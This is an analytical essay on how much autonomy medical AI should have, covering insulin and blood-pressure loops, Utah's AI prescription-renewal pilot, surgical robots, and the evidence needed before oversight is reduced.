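When software controls a drug, an error can directly give the patient the wrong dose. Yet some of the most autonomous systems in everyday medicine control drugs. Hundreds of thousands of people with diabetes wear an insulin pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes, day and night, without a clinician monitoring it.

These pumps keep one measurement near a target. Some newer systems use a language model to question a patient and decide whether a prescription should continue. These systems fail in different ways from the pumps, so a good record for the pumps is little reason to trust them.

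### How an insulin loop works

A closed loop measures the effect of its last action and uses the result to choose the next one. Automated insulin delivery has five parts:

1. A sensor under the skin estimates blood sugar about every five minutes.
2. A controller predicts where blood sugar is heading, allowing for insulin that is still working.
3. A pump delivers a little more or less insulin.
4. Limits in the software cap how much it can deliver.
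5. An alarm alerts the wearer if blood sugar goes too low or too high, or if the readings stop.

Control-IQ, a widely used insulin controller, predicts glucose levels 30 minutes ahead. It raises the background flow of insulin if the predicted level is above 160 mg/dL and stops the flow if it is below 70. Above 180, it can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour, of 60% of the amount the standard calculation recommends.

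The 60% rule can limit the harm when a sensor reads too high. Take a hypothetical patient whose blood sugar falls by 50 mg/dL for each unit of insulin. The true level is 140, but the sensor reads 220. A full correction to Control-IQ's target of 110 would be 2.2 units, which would lower the patient's level to a dangerous 30. The pump instead gives 1.3 units, which lowers it to about 74, just inside the normal range. The alarm is less help because it relies on the same sensor. If the sensor still reads 80 too high, the pump displays 154 and the alarm doesn't sound.

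If the readings stop, the pump goes back to a background rate that the patient and clinician programmed. This is a better fallback than switching off, since someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours without insulin. Most of these systems need the wearer to tell them about meals, because food raises blood sugar faster than injected insulin can lower it.

Brown and colleagues (2019) tested Control-IQ for six months in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Among those using it, time in the target blood sugar range of 70 to 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71%, while a control group with a sensor and an ordinary pump stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but one person using Control-IQ developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

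### Blood pressure during surgery

Anaesthetists often give noradrenaline, a vasopressor, to stop a patient's blood pressure from falling during an operation. They adjust the infusion pump by hand while doing several other things. Joosten and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 30 patients having abdominal surgery to manual adjustment or to a controller that read the pressure from a line in an artery and adjusted the infusion automatically. Patients spent a median of 15.4% of the operation with low blood pressure under manual control and 1.6% under the controller.

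Later trials had similar results. In another 38-patient trial by Joosten's group, the controller ran alongside software that advised on fluids, and the share of time patients spent with low blood pressure fell from 21.5% to 1.2%. Desebbe and colleagues (2022) reported a similar advantage in intensive care after heart surgery.

These trials were too small to show whether patients had fewer complications, and steadier blood pressure may not guarantee that. In POISE-3, a trial of 7,490 surgical patients, Marcucci and colleagues (2023) found that a strategy of avoiding low blood pressure led to about as many vascular complications as one of avoiding high blood pressure. The case for the controller is that it does the tedious job of keeping blood pressure steady more accurately than a busy anaesthetist, though it is less clear whether patients need that accuracy.

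### Why doctors could tolerate the loops

Both loops measure the effects of the doses they give. If the noradrenaline controller gives slightly too much, blood pressure rises within a minute or two, the controller cuts the dose, and the drug wears off in minutes. In terms of the harm formula, the loop catches many of its own errors, while small steps and hard limits reduce the chance that an uncaught error does serious harm. Insulin acts for hours, so an excess is harder to correct, and its controllers need a prediction and a stricter cap.

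People also agree on the goal of closed-loop drug delivery, and an anaesthetist or a diabetes clinic sets the target. By contrast, doctors disagree about what the AI Clinician should aim for in sepsis treatment.

A controller can still hold blood pressure steady while the patient gets worse. If someone is bleeding internally, the controller will keep raising the noradrenaline dose, and the pressure on the screen will look normal for a while, so the warning sign is the rising dose. A pressure sensor that slips 20 centimetres below the heart reads about 15 mmHg too high, which would make the controller withdraw the drug from a patient who needs it. In the operating theatre, an anaesthetist is there to notice both problems.

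### The Utah waiver

A prescription renewal has no such loop. The patient may take the drug for three months before anyone measures anything.

On 6 January 2026, Utah announced that a chatbot from Doctronic could renew prescriptions for residents with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but a 2024 law allows a state office to suspend some rules while a company tests an AI product.

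In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, the state agreed not to enforce certain licensing and telehealth rules against Doctronic, or conduct rules against doctors whose only role is to have renewals issued under their names. Federal law still applies, and injured patients can still sue. The agreement ran for 12 months from signing and could be extended once, by up to 12 more.

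It covers 192 drugs. Many are low-risk, such as vitamin D, antihistamines and creams for inflamed skin, and many others are common treatments for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and depression. But the list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can kill people who have had a heart attack. It originally included a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, even though the state says the AI will not handle addictive substances. The state has since removed one drug but did not name it in its slides for the medical board.

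### What happens to a request

A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries American prescriptions. If the dose differs, a doctor takes over. The chatbot then asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works and what else they take. It also asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and necessary blood tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The fee is $4, according to Medical Economics (2026).

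The chatbot cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor, and the pharmacist is told that an AI system issued the renewal.

The agreement reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | Doctor's review | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | No |
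| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards | Yes |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Yes |

The move to phase three affects the catch rate most. Suppose one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, and the chatbot issues 10,000. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including any of the ten dangerous renewals, and the doctor may read a sampled renewal weeks after the patient started the tablets. Sampling can help estimate how often the chatbot errs, but pharmacists and patients would have to catch nearly all the individual errors.

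### The company's evidence

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The company's founders co-wrote the study. More importantly, treating a sore throat in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on flecainide.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports more relevant results from the pilot's first five months, when a doctor still had to approve every renewal. For every 1,000 requests, the chatbot recommended about 720 renewals and referred 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before approving the other 65 or so. A second doctor reviewed these and approved about two-thirds,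 leaving roughly 22 that neither doctor would approve without more information. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

Doctors disagree with one another as well as with the chatbot, and State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Only the disputed renewals went to a second doctor, though, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the chatbot had collected, so if a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the doctor and the chatbot could agree and both be wrong.

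Blood tests are the clearest example. Spironolactone and lisinopril, both on the list, can together raise potassium enough to stop the heart, often without earlier symptoms. A patient who feels well will give the chatbot reassuring answers. The chatbot asks whether patients have had their blood tests, but somebody also has to check the results.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's health record, weighing the advantages against how doctors ordinarily make these decisions. Its later slides list improved health record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

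About three months after launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The note also reports that an outside team had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the system, and that the office did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits". The lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because doctors were there to stop bad renewals, and even 250 patients without a serious error would be compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 80.

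### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued on medical grounds that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and look for side effects and new interactions. Without this, they warned, patients may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

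The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were still reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the chatbot had to ask about the things the board listed. It also told the board that such letters should originate in public meetings.

The board compared the chatbot with a doctor who carefully reassesses the patient at every refill, but Doctronic claims in its application that clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient, or after a standard set of questions. If most renewals happen that way, a chatbot that always asks about side effects could be an improvement. Without it, a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of tablets, and someone who stops taking apixaban can have a stroke. Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties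 have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas.

The board's argument is stronger against later phases than against the one it asked the state to suspend. The American College of Physicians (2026), in a letter supporting stronger safeguards, argued that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and that a refill request can reveal a worsening illness. For example, someone who needs a new asthma inhaler every three weeks has a problem that another inhaler won't solve. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight, a standard that, taken literally, would also rule out insulin pumps.

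Other critics object mainly to how Utah approved the system. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, and that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approval of one use can quickly lead to others.

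### Since July 2026

In early July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In early August, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the company was still in phase one. The best-known experiment in autonomous prescribing had therefore produced evidence only about assistive use. The state had begun an independent review and formed a working group with the medical board.

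The plans for phase two, when the chatbot starts to act alone, had also become less clear. The agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients at that stage, but Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10% of cases.

In October, the state expanded the programme by authorising Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 500 daily after the software issues them, and then check a weekly sample. The software uses facial photographs and answers to structured questions, and can choose only from treatments that the company approved in advance. It does not treat severe acne or prescribe tablets. August AI, another refill service, had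 approval but had not started.

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals.

The waiver cannot settle the federal questions. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission first. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but a spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots.

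### UpDoc's fixed protocol

The FDA cleared UpDoc's software in December 2025. Patients talk to an AI assistant, but a fixed protocol determines changes in treatment, and a clinician supervises.

The approach grew out of research at Stanford. Nayak and colleagues (2023) gave 16 adults with type 2 diabetes a smart speaker that asked each day about their blood sugar and insulin, then told them what dose to take under a protocol their clinician had chosen. Another 16 received standard care. After eight weeks, 13 people in the speaker group had their blood sugar under control, compared with four in the standard care group. The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the speaker and more than 56 without it. The trial was small and short, but it addressed slow dose adjustment, a common failing of diabetes care.

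A typical protocol for long-acting insulin might add two units if the morning readings stay above target and cut the dose after any low reading. Engineers can test such a rule on every plausible combination of readings, but they can't test every possible open-ended conversation. The conversation can still introduce errors, for instance if the software hears "one-fourteen" as "one-forty". But a single misheard number can change the dose only by a small step, and the patient measures again the next morning. The process works like the pump's loop, but more slowly and with a person relaying the readings.

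Doctronic's chatbot has a nominally narrower job because it can't change doses, but it has more to judge. It must decide whether an account of someone's health is complete and whether anything in it is a reason to stop.

### One word for three tasks

"Prescribing" can mean renewing a drug, changing its dose or starting it, and these tasks justify different degrees of autonomy.

| Task | What the software must get right | Reasonable arrangement on present evidence |
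|---|---|---|
| Renewing a stable drug | Whether anything has changed since a clinician last decided | Doctor approves; low-risk drugs are the best candidates for review afterwards |
| Changing a dose | The size of the step, and when to stop | Autonomous within a fixed protocol, if someone measures the effect often |
| Starting a drug | The diagnosis, the choice of drug and reasons not to treat | Doctor approves; possible exceptions where both the condition and the drug are low-risk |

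The risk of automated prescribing depends on the drug as much as the task. If Nolla's software mistakes another rash for acne, the patient usually ends up with irritated skin and a delay in getting the right treatment. Renewing a prescription sounds like a more modest power than diagnosing and treating a rash, but a patient could die if Doctronic's software renewed flecainide for someone who had not mentioned a recent heart attack.

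Utah's agreement nevertheless moves all of Doctronic's drugs through the same phases together. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, phase one would average little more than one patient per drug. Since most requests will be for a few common drugs, doctors may never review a flecainide renewal before the chatbot starts issuing them. Medical Economics describes the requirement as 250 reviews for each class of drug, which would be a much better test. Utah has been stricter with Legion Health, a company whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. Doctronic's agreement lists the same kind of measure but sets no pass mark, and Doctronic's 91% would have fallen short of Legion's.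 A state could also set the pass mark by drug, so that vitamin D moves to sampling early and flecainide stays with a doctor.

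## Surgery

Surgery is the usual example of work where a machine should have very little autonomy. Someone may catch an error in a note or a dose before it does harm, but a misplaced cut does harm immediately. Surgeons can repair some of the damage, but a cut nerve or bile duct may never work normally again.

A supervising surgeon has little time to step in. An instrument moving at 50 millimetres a second travels 25 millimetres in the half second or so that a person needs to notice a mistake and react. If it cuts the main artery to a kidney, the patient can lose around half a litre of blood a minute.

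The body is also hard to predict. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* compares surgical instruments to a car and the anatomy to the road and its surroundings, and attributes most of the difficulty to the anatomy. Organs vary between patients, and different organs can look alike. Tissue moves with every breath and every contraction of the gut, and it changes shape when an instrument pushes on it.

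All of this applies when a surgeon frees a gallbladder from the liver, but much less of it applies to cutting a thigh bone to fit an implant, which machines have done for decades.

### Surgical robots by level

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) identified 49 surgical robots in FDA records from 2015 to 2023. It rated each one on a scale much like that of Yang and colleagues, except that it starts at level 1.

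| Level | Robots | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: robot assistance | 42 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci, for keyhole surgery |
| 2: task autonomy | 4 | Performs a set task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet after the surgeon completes a map |
| 3: conditional autonomy | 3 | Produces a plan for the patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
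| 4 and 5: high and full autonomy | 0 | | |

Of the other two robots at level 3, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. The hair transplant robot therefore ranks two levels above a da Vinci that a surgeon is using to repair a heart valve, although its mistakes are far less dangerous. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that risk depends on the procedure.

Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, including all three at level 3 but 13 of the 42 at level 1. Most reached the market because their makers showed they were substantially equivalent to an existing device. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which each new device is equivalent to the last but the small changes add up to a much more complex machine. So far the FDA has been able to rely on the surgeon, who must choose what the robot does even at levels 2 and 3.

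Little had changed by September 2026, when *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* (Prat, Francos and colleagues, 2026) reported that no commercial system had reached level 4 or 5. It also put about 6% of cleared robots at level 3, which matches the earlier count and may come from it. Other specialists rate the same machines differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, while *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts bone-milling robots at level 4.

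### Advanced robots with no autonomy

Surgeons performed about 3.15 million operations with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The robot copies the surgeon's hand movements on a smaller scale and without the tremor, and the operation stops if the surgeon lets go of the controls.

A robot can look autonomous even when a surgeon is controlling it. In July 2026 the New York Sun ran the headline *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026), but according to the line below it, skilled surgeons had controlled the robots remotely. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which surgeons used humanoid robots holding ordinary keyhole instruments to remove two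 gallbladders from live pigs.

The study tested how well a cheap, general-purpose humanoid robot can copy a surgeon's hand movements. When tracing a straight line, the instrument tip strayed by 1.3 millimetres on average, but on a circle 80 millimetres across it was off by about 10 millimetres. Surgical robots in clinical use are accurate to about 1 millimetre. The humanoid also lagged 156 milliseconds behind the operator, slightly more than the 150 milliseconds engineers consider desirable. Better motors and calibration could fix both the inaccuracy and the delay, but they would not move the robot beyond level 1.

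### Sewing bowel in live pigs

The best-known experiment in autonomous soft-tissue surgery is from 2022, when Saeidi and colleagues used the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) to sew together the cut ends of the small intestine in four live pigs, working through small openings. A person approved the robot's stitching plan and the robot then sewed, which is why *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* classes STAR as level 3. Its stitches were more evenly spaced and more consistent in depth than those of expert surgeons, according to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*.

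*Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that the STAR robot placed only 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt. That rate would be terrible for cutting but is tolerable for stitching, because the robot or the surgeon can withdraw a badly placed needle and try again before anything leaks.

In another STAR experiment, the robot asked for help when its confidence was low. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (Singh, 2022) reports that the robot placed 94.7% of stitches accurately on its own and 98.1% when a surgeon intervened in a quarter of the work. The share of inaccurate stitches fell by almost two-thirds, from 5.3% to 1.9%. Asking for help in this way uses a surgeon's time more efficiently than having them watch every stitch, provided that the robot's confidence is low when it is likely to make a mistake.

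The pig experiment covered one task in a longer operation. People had exposed the bowel and prepared it for sewing, and STAR relied on markers for guidance. A leak from the join is the complication surgeons fear most, and four animals are too few to show how often it happens. If one join in 20 leaked, there would still be about an 80% chance of seeing no leaks in four pigs.

### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

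STAR's engineers wrote much of its planning by hand. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a robot to imitate people. The robot performed one part of a gallbladder removal, in which it clipped shut and then cut the duct and the artery that lead to the gallbladder. The sequence has 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips and makes one cut on each tube, returning to its starting position after every clip and cut.

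SRT-H consists of two models. The upper one takes in the video and outputs an instruction in words, either the next task or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The lower one turns the instruction into movements. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders from a supplier. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, recorded the demonstrations with a da Vinci robot. In some, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover.

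Recovery matters because small failure rates add up over a long sequence. If each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time and the robot could not correct a failure, it would complete the sequence 84% of the time. If it corrected nine failures in ten, it would succeed 98% of the time. Videos on the *SRT-H* (2025) project page show such corrections. In one, the clip applier moves toward both tubes, and the upper model redirects it to one.

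The robot completed the sequence without human intervention on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had trained on. It was slower than a human surgeon, according to Electronics360. The results are encouraging but don't establish reliability, since a robot that failed in three out of ten operations would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The setting also removed much of the operation's danger. The organs did not bleed or move with breathing, although the robot could still operate when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood. In the training setup, a third robot arm held the tissue still. People had separated the duct and the artery from the surrounding tissue by hand, and the researchers excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct.

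Those two omissions matter because the most feared error in this operation is to mistake the main bile duct for the gallbladder's duct and cut it. Surgeons guard against this by clearing away tissue until they can see exactly two tubes entering the gallbladder. SRT-H started work after this step, so the most dangerous judgement had already been made.

### Live animals in 2026

In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported a similar approach in live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits, and trained a model to control two robot arms. The robot then removed the appendix in three of four other rabbits. It could activate its electrically heated instrument only if five conditions held, including that the instrument's jaws were closed and the operator had given permission.

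Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. The robot was supposed to identify from the video whether to grasp, lift, approach or cut, but this software failed with the camera used in the live operations, so the surgeon had to press a key to tell the robot which phase it was in. The robot could make a cut, but it still depended on the surgeon for the more important decision of when to make it.

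Cutting is also hard to practise because each appendix can be cut only once. The surgeon rehearsed on each rabbit with the current switched off, so at most four of the 849 demonstrations showed the surgeon dividing the appendix. Hansen and colleagues had the same problem with gallbladders, so they had their assistants stop before closing the scissors on every repetition but the last.

Yee and colleagues also compared 31 designs for the model in a simulator. The designs that predicted the surgeon's recorded movements most accurately tended to be less safe when they controlled the simulated robot. A developer who judged designs only by their accuracy on recordings could therefore choose a more dangerous one.

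In a second experiment from that month, a robot did a less dangerous job for a whole operation. It held the camera, which an assistant usually does in keyhole surgery, while surgeons removed a kidney from each of two live pigs (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026, *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*).

| Surgeon's experience | Length of operation | Share of time without intervention | Reason for intervention |
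|---|---|---|---|
| 27 years | 16.2 minutes | 90.8% | Wiping the lens |
| 5 years | 35.4 minutes | 76.6% | Four manual corrections, mostly after unexpected events |

The robot kept the picture steadier than a human assistant did when holding the camera for the second pig's other kidney. But it did worse when the second pig's bowel swelled, because the software misidentified the bowel as the fatty tissue it was trained to recognise and moved the camera when it should not have. In this small test, the robot was less reliable for the less experienced surgeon, who might have benefited most from a good assistant.

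None of these learning robots has operated on a human patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a January 2026 review, found no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI in patients having chest surgery.

### Machines that already cut patients

Gumbs and colleagues give three examples of older machines that operate on patients every day with nobody guiding the tool. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon enters the settings and fixes the eye in place, then lasers cut a flap in the cornea and reshape the tissue beneath it. In joint replacement, a robot mills the bone after the surgeon has approved a plan and matched it to the patient's position. In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. All three change the body permanently, so irreversible harm cannot by itself rule out autonomy.

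*Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes an international technical report that divides a system's work into generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. With a bone-milling robot, software can generate the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and both monitor. The surgeon can take an hour to review the plan and ask a colleague about it before the robot starts cutting. If the robot chose its own cuts, the supervising surgeon would have to judge each one as it happened.

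Approving a surgical plan in advance works only if the patient still matches the plan when the cutting starts. Bone keeps its shape under a cutter, and a laser can track small eye movements faster than a surgeon could. *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a robot that drills the jaw and inserts dental implants while a camera follows the patient's head. A plan for cutting through the fat around a bile duct would be out of date after the first pull, because pulling changes the tissue's shape.

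Robots that mill bone or deliver radiosurgery can also stop partway without making matters much worse. A surgeon can finish milling the bone by hand, and a radiosurgery team can resume an interrupted dose. But if a robot stops halfway through dividing an artery, it creates an emergency.

Gumbs and colleagues rate machines such as lasers that follow the surgeon's settings at level 4, which seems too high. Such a laser makes no medical decision and would be closer to level 2 on Yang and colleagues' scale. These examples show that doctors tolerate automatic execution, but they provide little evidence about whether doctors would tolerate automatic judgement.

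Even automatic execution has seriously harmed patients. In the 1980s, software faults in a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. Its designers had relied on software for protection that earlier models had provided with hardware. Honl and colleagues (2003) randomly assigned 154 patients to have a hip replaced by hand or with ROBODOC, an early bone-milling robot. The robot failed in 13 of 74 operations, which surgeons then finished manually. Patients whose operations it completed had legs closer to equal in length than patients who had manual surgery. But milling the bone accurately did not protect the muscles around it, and 18% of these patients later dislocated the hip, compared with 4% after manual surgery.

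Gumbs and colleagues add that implanted defibrillators work at level 5 "in all but name". A defibrillator, though not a surgical robot, detects a deadly heart rhythm and gives a shock within seconds, and people accept its autonomy because no doctor could arrive in time. The speed of harm is therefore a reason to keep a surgeon in control only when the surgeon can respond better than the machine.

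### One operation, six steps

Pore, Li and colleagues argue in *Autonomous Navigation for Robot-Assisted Intraluminal and Endovascular Procedures* (2023) that each phase of a procedure needs its own definition of the levels. The table rates the steps of a keyhole operation to remove a section of bowel containing a tumour and rejoin the ends. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence so far.

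| Step | When an error does harm | Can the surgeon undo it? | Closest evidence | Reasonable arrangement now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning what to remove | Once the cutting starts | Yes, until then | Cleared robots that plan bone cuts and biopsies | Software suggests, surgeon decides |
| Controlling the camera | Within seconds, if the surgeon keeps cutting | Usually, by pausing | Kidney removal in two live pigs | Trials of an autonomous camera that the surgeon can override |
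| Cutting | At once | Often not | Excised pig organs and four live rabbits | Surgeon cuts |
| Suturing the bowel | Hours or days later, if the join leaks | Yes, before the operation ends | Four live pigs | Trials in which a robot sews an approved plan and a surgeon watches |
| Stopping a bleed | Within seconds or minutes | Partly | Experimental robots that suck away blood | Surgeon stops it |
| Writing the operative note | When someone relies on the note | Yes, if someone notices | AI scribes in clinics | Software drafts, surgeon checks |

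Camera control is a good first task to automate because a bad view harms the patient only if the surgeon keeps operating despite it, and automating it would also free an assistant. The case for automation is weakest for responding to a bleed, because blood hides the tissue that the software needs to detect, each bleed is different, and a wrong move can tear the vessel further. Clearing the blood is a more modest task to automate, and it would help a surgeon find the source.

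Singh considers documentation one of the tasks that automated systems do relatively well, but an AI scribe works from speech, and surgeons don't describe everything they do. Unless the surgeon narrates or the software can interpret the video, the draft note may leave out which vessel the surgeon tied off, a detail another surgeon may need in an emergency a week later.

Rating the steps separately has its own weakness, because the steps affect one another. A robot may sew well, but it should stop if a vessel behind the bowel starts to bleed. Someone or something has to notice that the operation has moved from one step to another. The surgeon did this in the rabbit experiment, and the camera robot struggled when a swollen bowel interrupted the expected sequence. If developers automate several steps one at a time, this task could fall to a surgeon who is no longer following the operation closely.

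Surgery is too broad a category for deciding how much autonomy to allow. Milling a thigh bone has more in common with delivering radiotherapy than with freeing a gallbladder, and even gallbladder removal includes both finding the duct and clipping it. It is more useful to decide autonomy for a single step on a particular kind of tissue, with a stated plan and a safe way to stop. A hospital that let a robot suture bowel under these conditions would also have to specify who watches for bleeding and how quickly that person can move the needle out of the way.

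## What research has to show before autonomy is raised

Each step up a scale of automation removes some human protection, so the developer has to show something that the level below did not require. For example, if a robot sews bowel well while a surgeon watches, the developer still has to show that it can do so alone. Festor and colleagues' five-level scale is useful for setting these requirements because its levels differ mainly in how closely a clinician follows the system. Level 0 is care without AI.

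| Step up | What the developer newly has to show | A study that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1: the system advises | Clinicians make better decisions with the advice than without it | A trial that randomly assigns clinicians or patients to care with or without the advice |
| 1 to 2: the system acts while a clinician watches | The clinician catches its errors in time | A simulation with planted errors |
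| 2 to 3: the clinician is only on call | The system calls for help when it needs it, early enough for the clinician to act | A test that includes cases outside the operating domain and times each handover |
| 3 to 4: nobody is on call | The system copes with everything in its operating domain, including its own failures | Follow-up of many uses in every part of the domain |

### Advice and supervision

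Software can be accurate without its advice helping clinicians. In the 2024 trial of a language model with 50 physicians, the model alone scored well, but the physicians who used it did little better than those who didn't. Festor and colleagues' light requirements for level 1 are reasonable for a fault that leaves the screen blank, but wrong advice can mislead clinicians. A trial therefore also has to include cases in which the advice is wrong.

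At level 2, researchers need to measure the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that clinicians stop. If clinicians stop 60 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. A hospital could use a test of that size to tell good supervision from poor, but not a catch rate of 95% from one of 90%.

The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones, because people miss rare errors more often. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases, supervisors would have to review 10,000 cases to encounter 100 errors. A quicker test with an error in every fifth case would probably overstate how well supervisors catch errors.

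### Calling for help

A level 3 system can fail by not calling a doctor when it should or by calling too often. Suppose a dosing system treats 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have conditions it can't handle. It calls a doctor for 90 of the 100 and for 500 of the others. Ten patients get the wrong treatment without warning, and 85% of the calls are unnecessary. A more cautious setting might reduce the missed cases to two but produce 3,000 unnecessary calls, and doctors who receive that many may begin to respond slowly.

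One useful test for language models is the risk-coverage curve, which Ye and colleagues describe in their survey of evaluation methods. It plots the error rate against the share of cases that the model answers. Suppose a model gets 8% of cases wrong when it answers all of them. If the error rate falls to 3% when the model declines the fifth of cases it is least sure about, its confidence helps to identify its errors. If the rate stays at 8%, its confidence is useless for deciding when to call a doctor.

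Timing needs a separate test, because a pump that alerts staff in the right cases but five minutes too late may be no safer than one that never alerts them.

### Nobody to the rescue

A good safety record at level 3 can hide failures that the on-call clinician corrected. If a pump has treated 1,000 patients without serious harm but called a doctor 40 times, a level 4 pump might have injured someone in up to 40 cases. Before removing the doctor, the developer should count each rescue as a failure unless the pump's own fallback would have kept the patient safe.

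Average performance is also less reassuring at level 4. A system might do well overall but badly with children or with one make of scanner, and no clinician would be there to notice. The developer can either test each part of the operating domain or remove the untested parts from it.

### Counting clean cases

The setting determines how low a rate of harm the developer has to demonstrate. The earlier example assumed a risk of serious harm of 1 in 1,000 per operation and 1 in 100,000 per clinical note. To show that the true risks were no higher, the developer could count cases without serious harm.

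If the true rate of serious harm is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper limit on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 operations without a serious harm, and ruling out 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 notes without one. The shortcut overestimates the upper limit for very small samples. For the eight gallbladders on which SRT-H succeeded, it gives 38%, while the exact formula gives 31%.

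The safer setting needs a hundred times as many cases, but its cases accumulate much faster. The University of Wisconsin's health system had produced more than 200,000 notes with its scribe by early 2026. A hospital that performs 100 robotic operations a year would need 30 years to reach 3,000.

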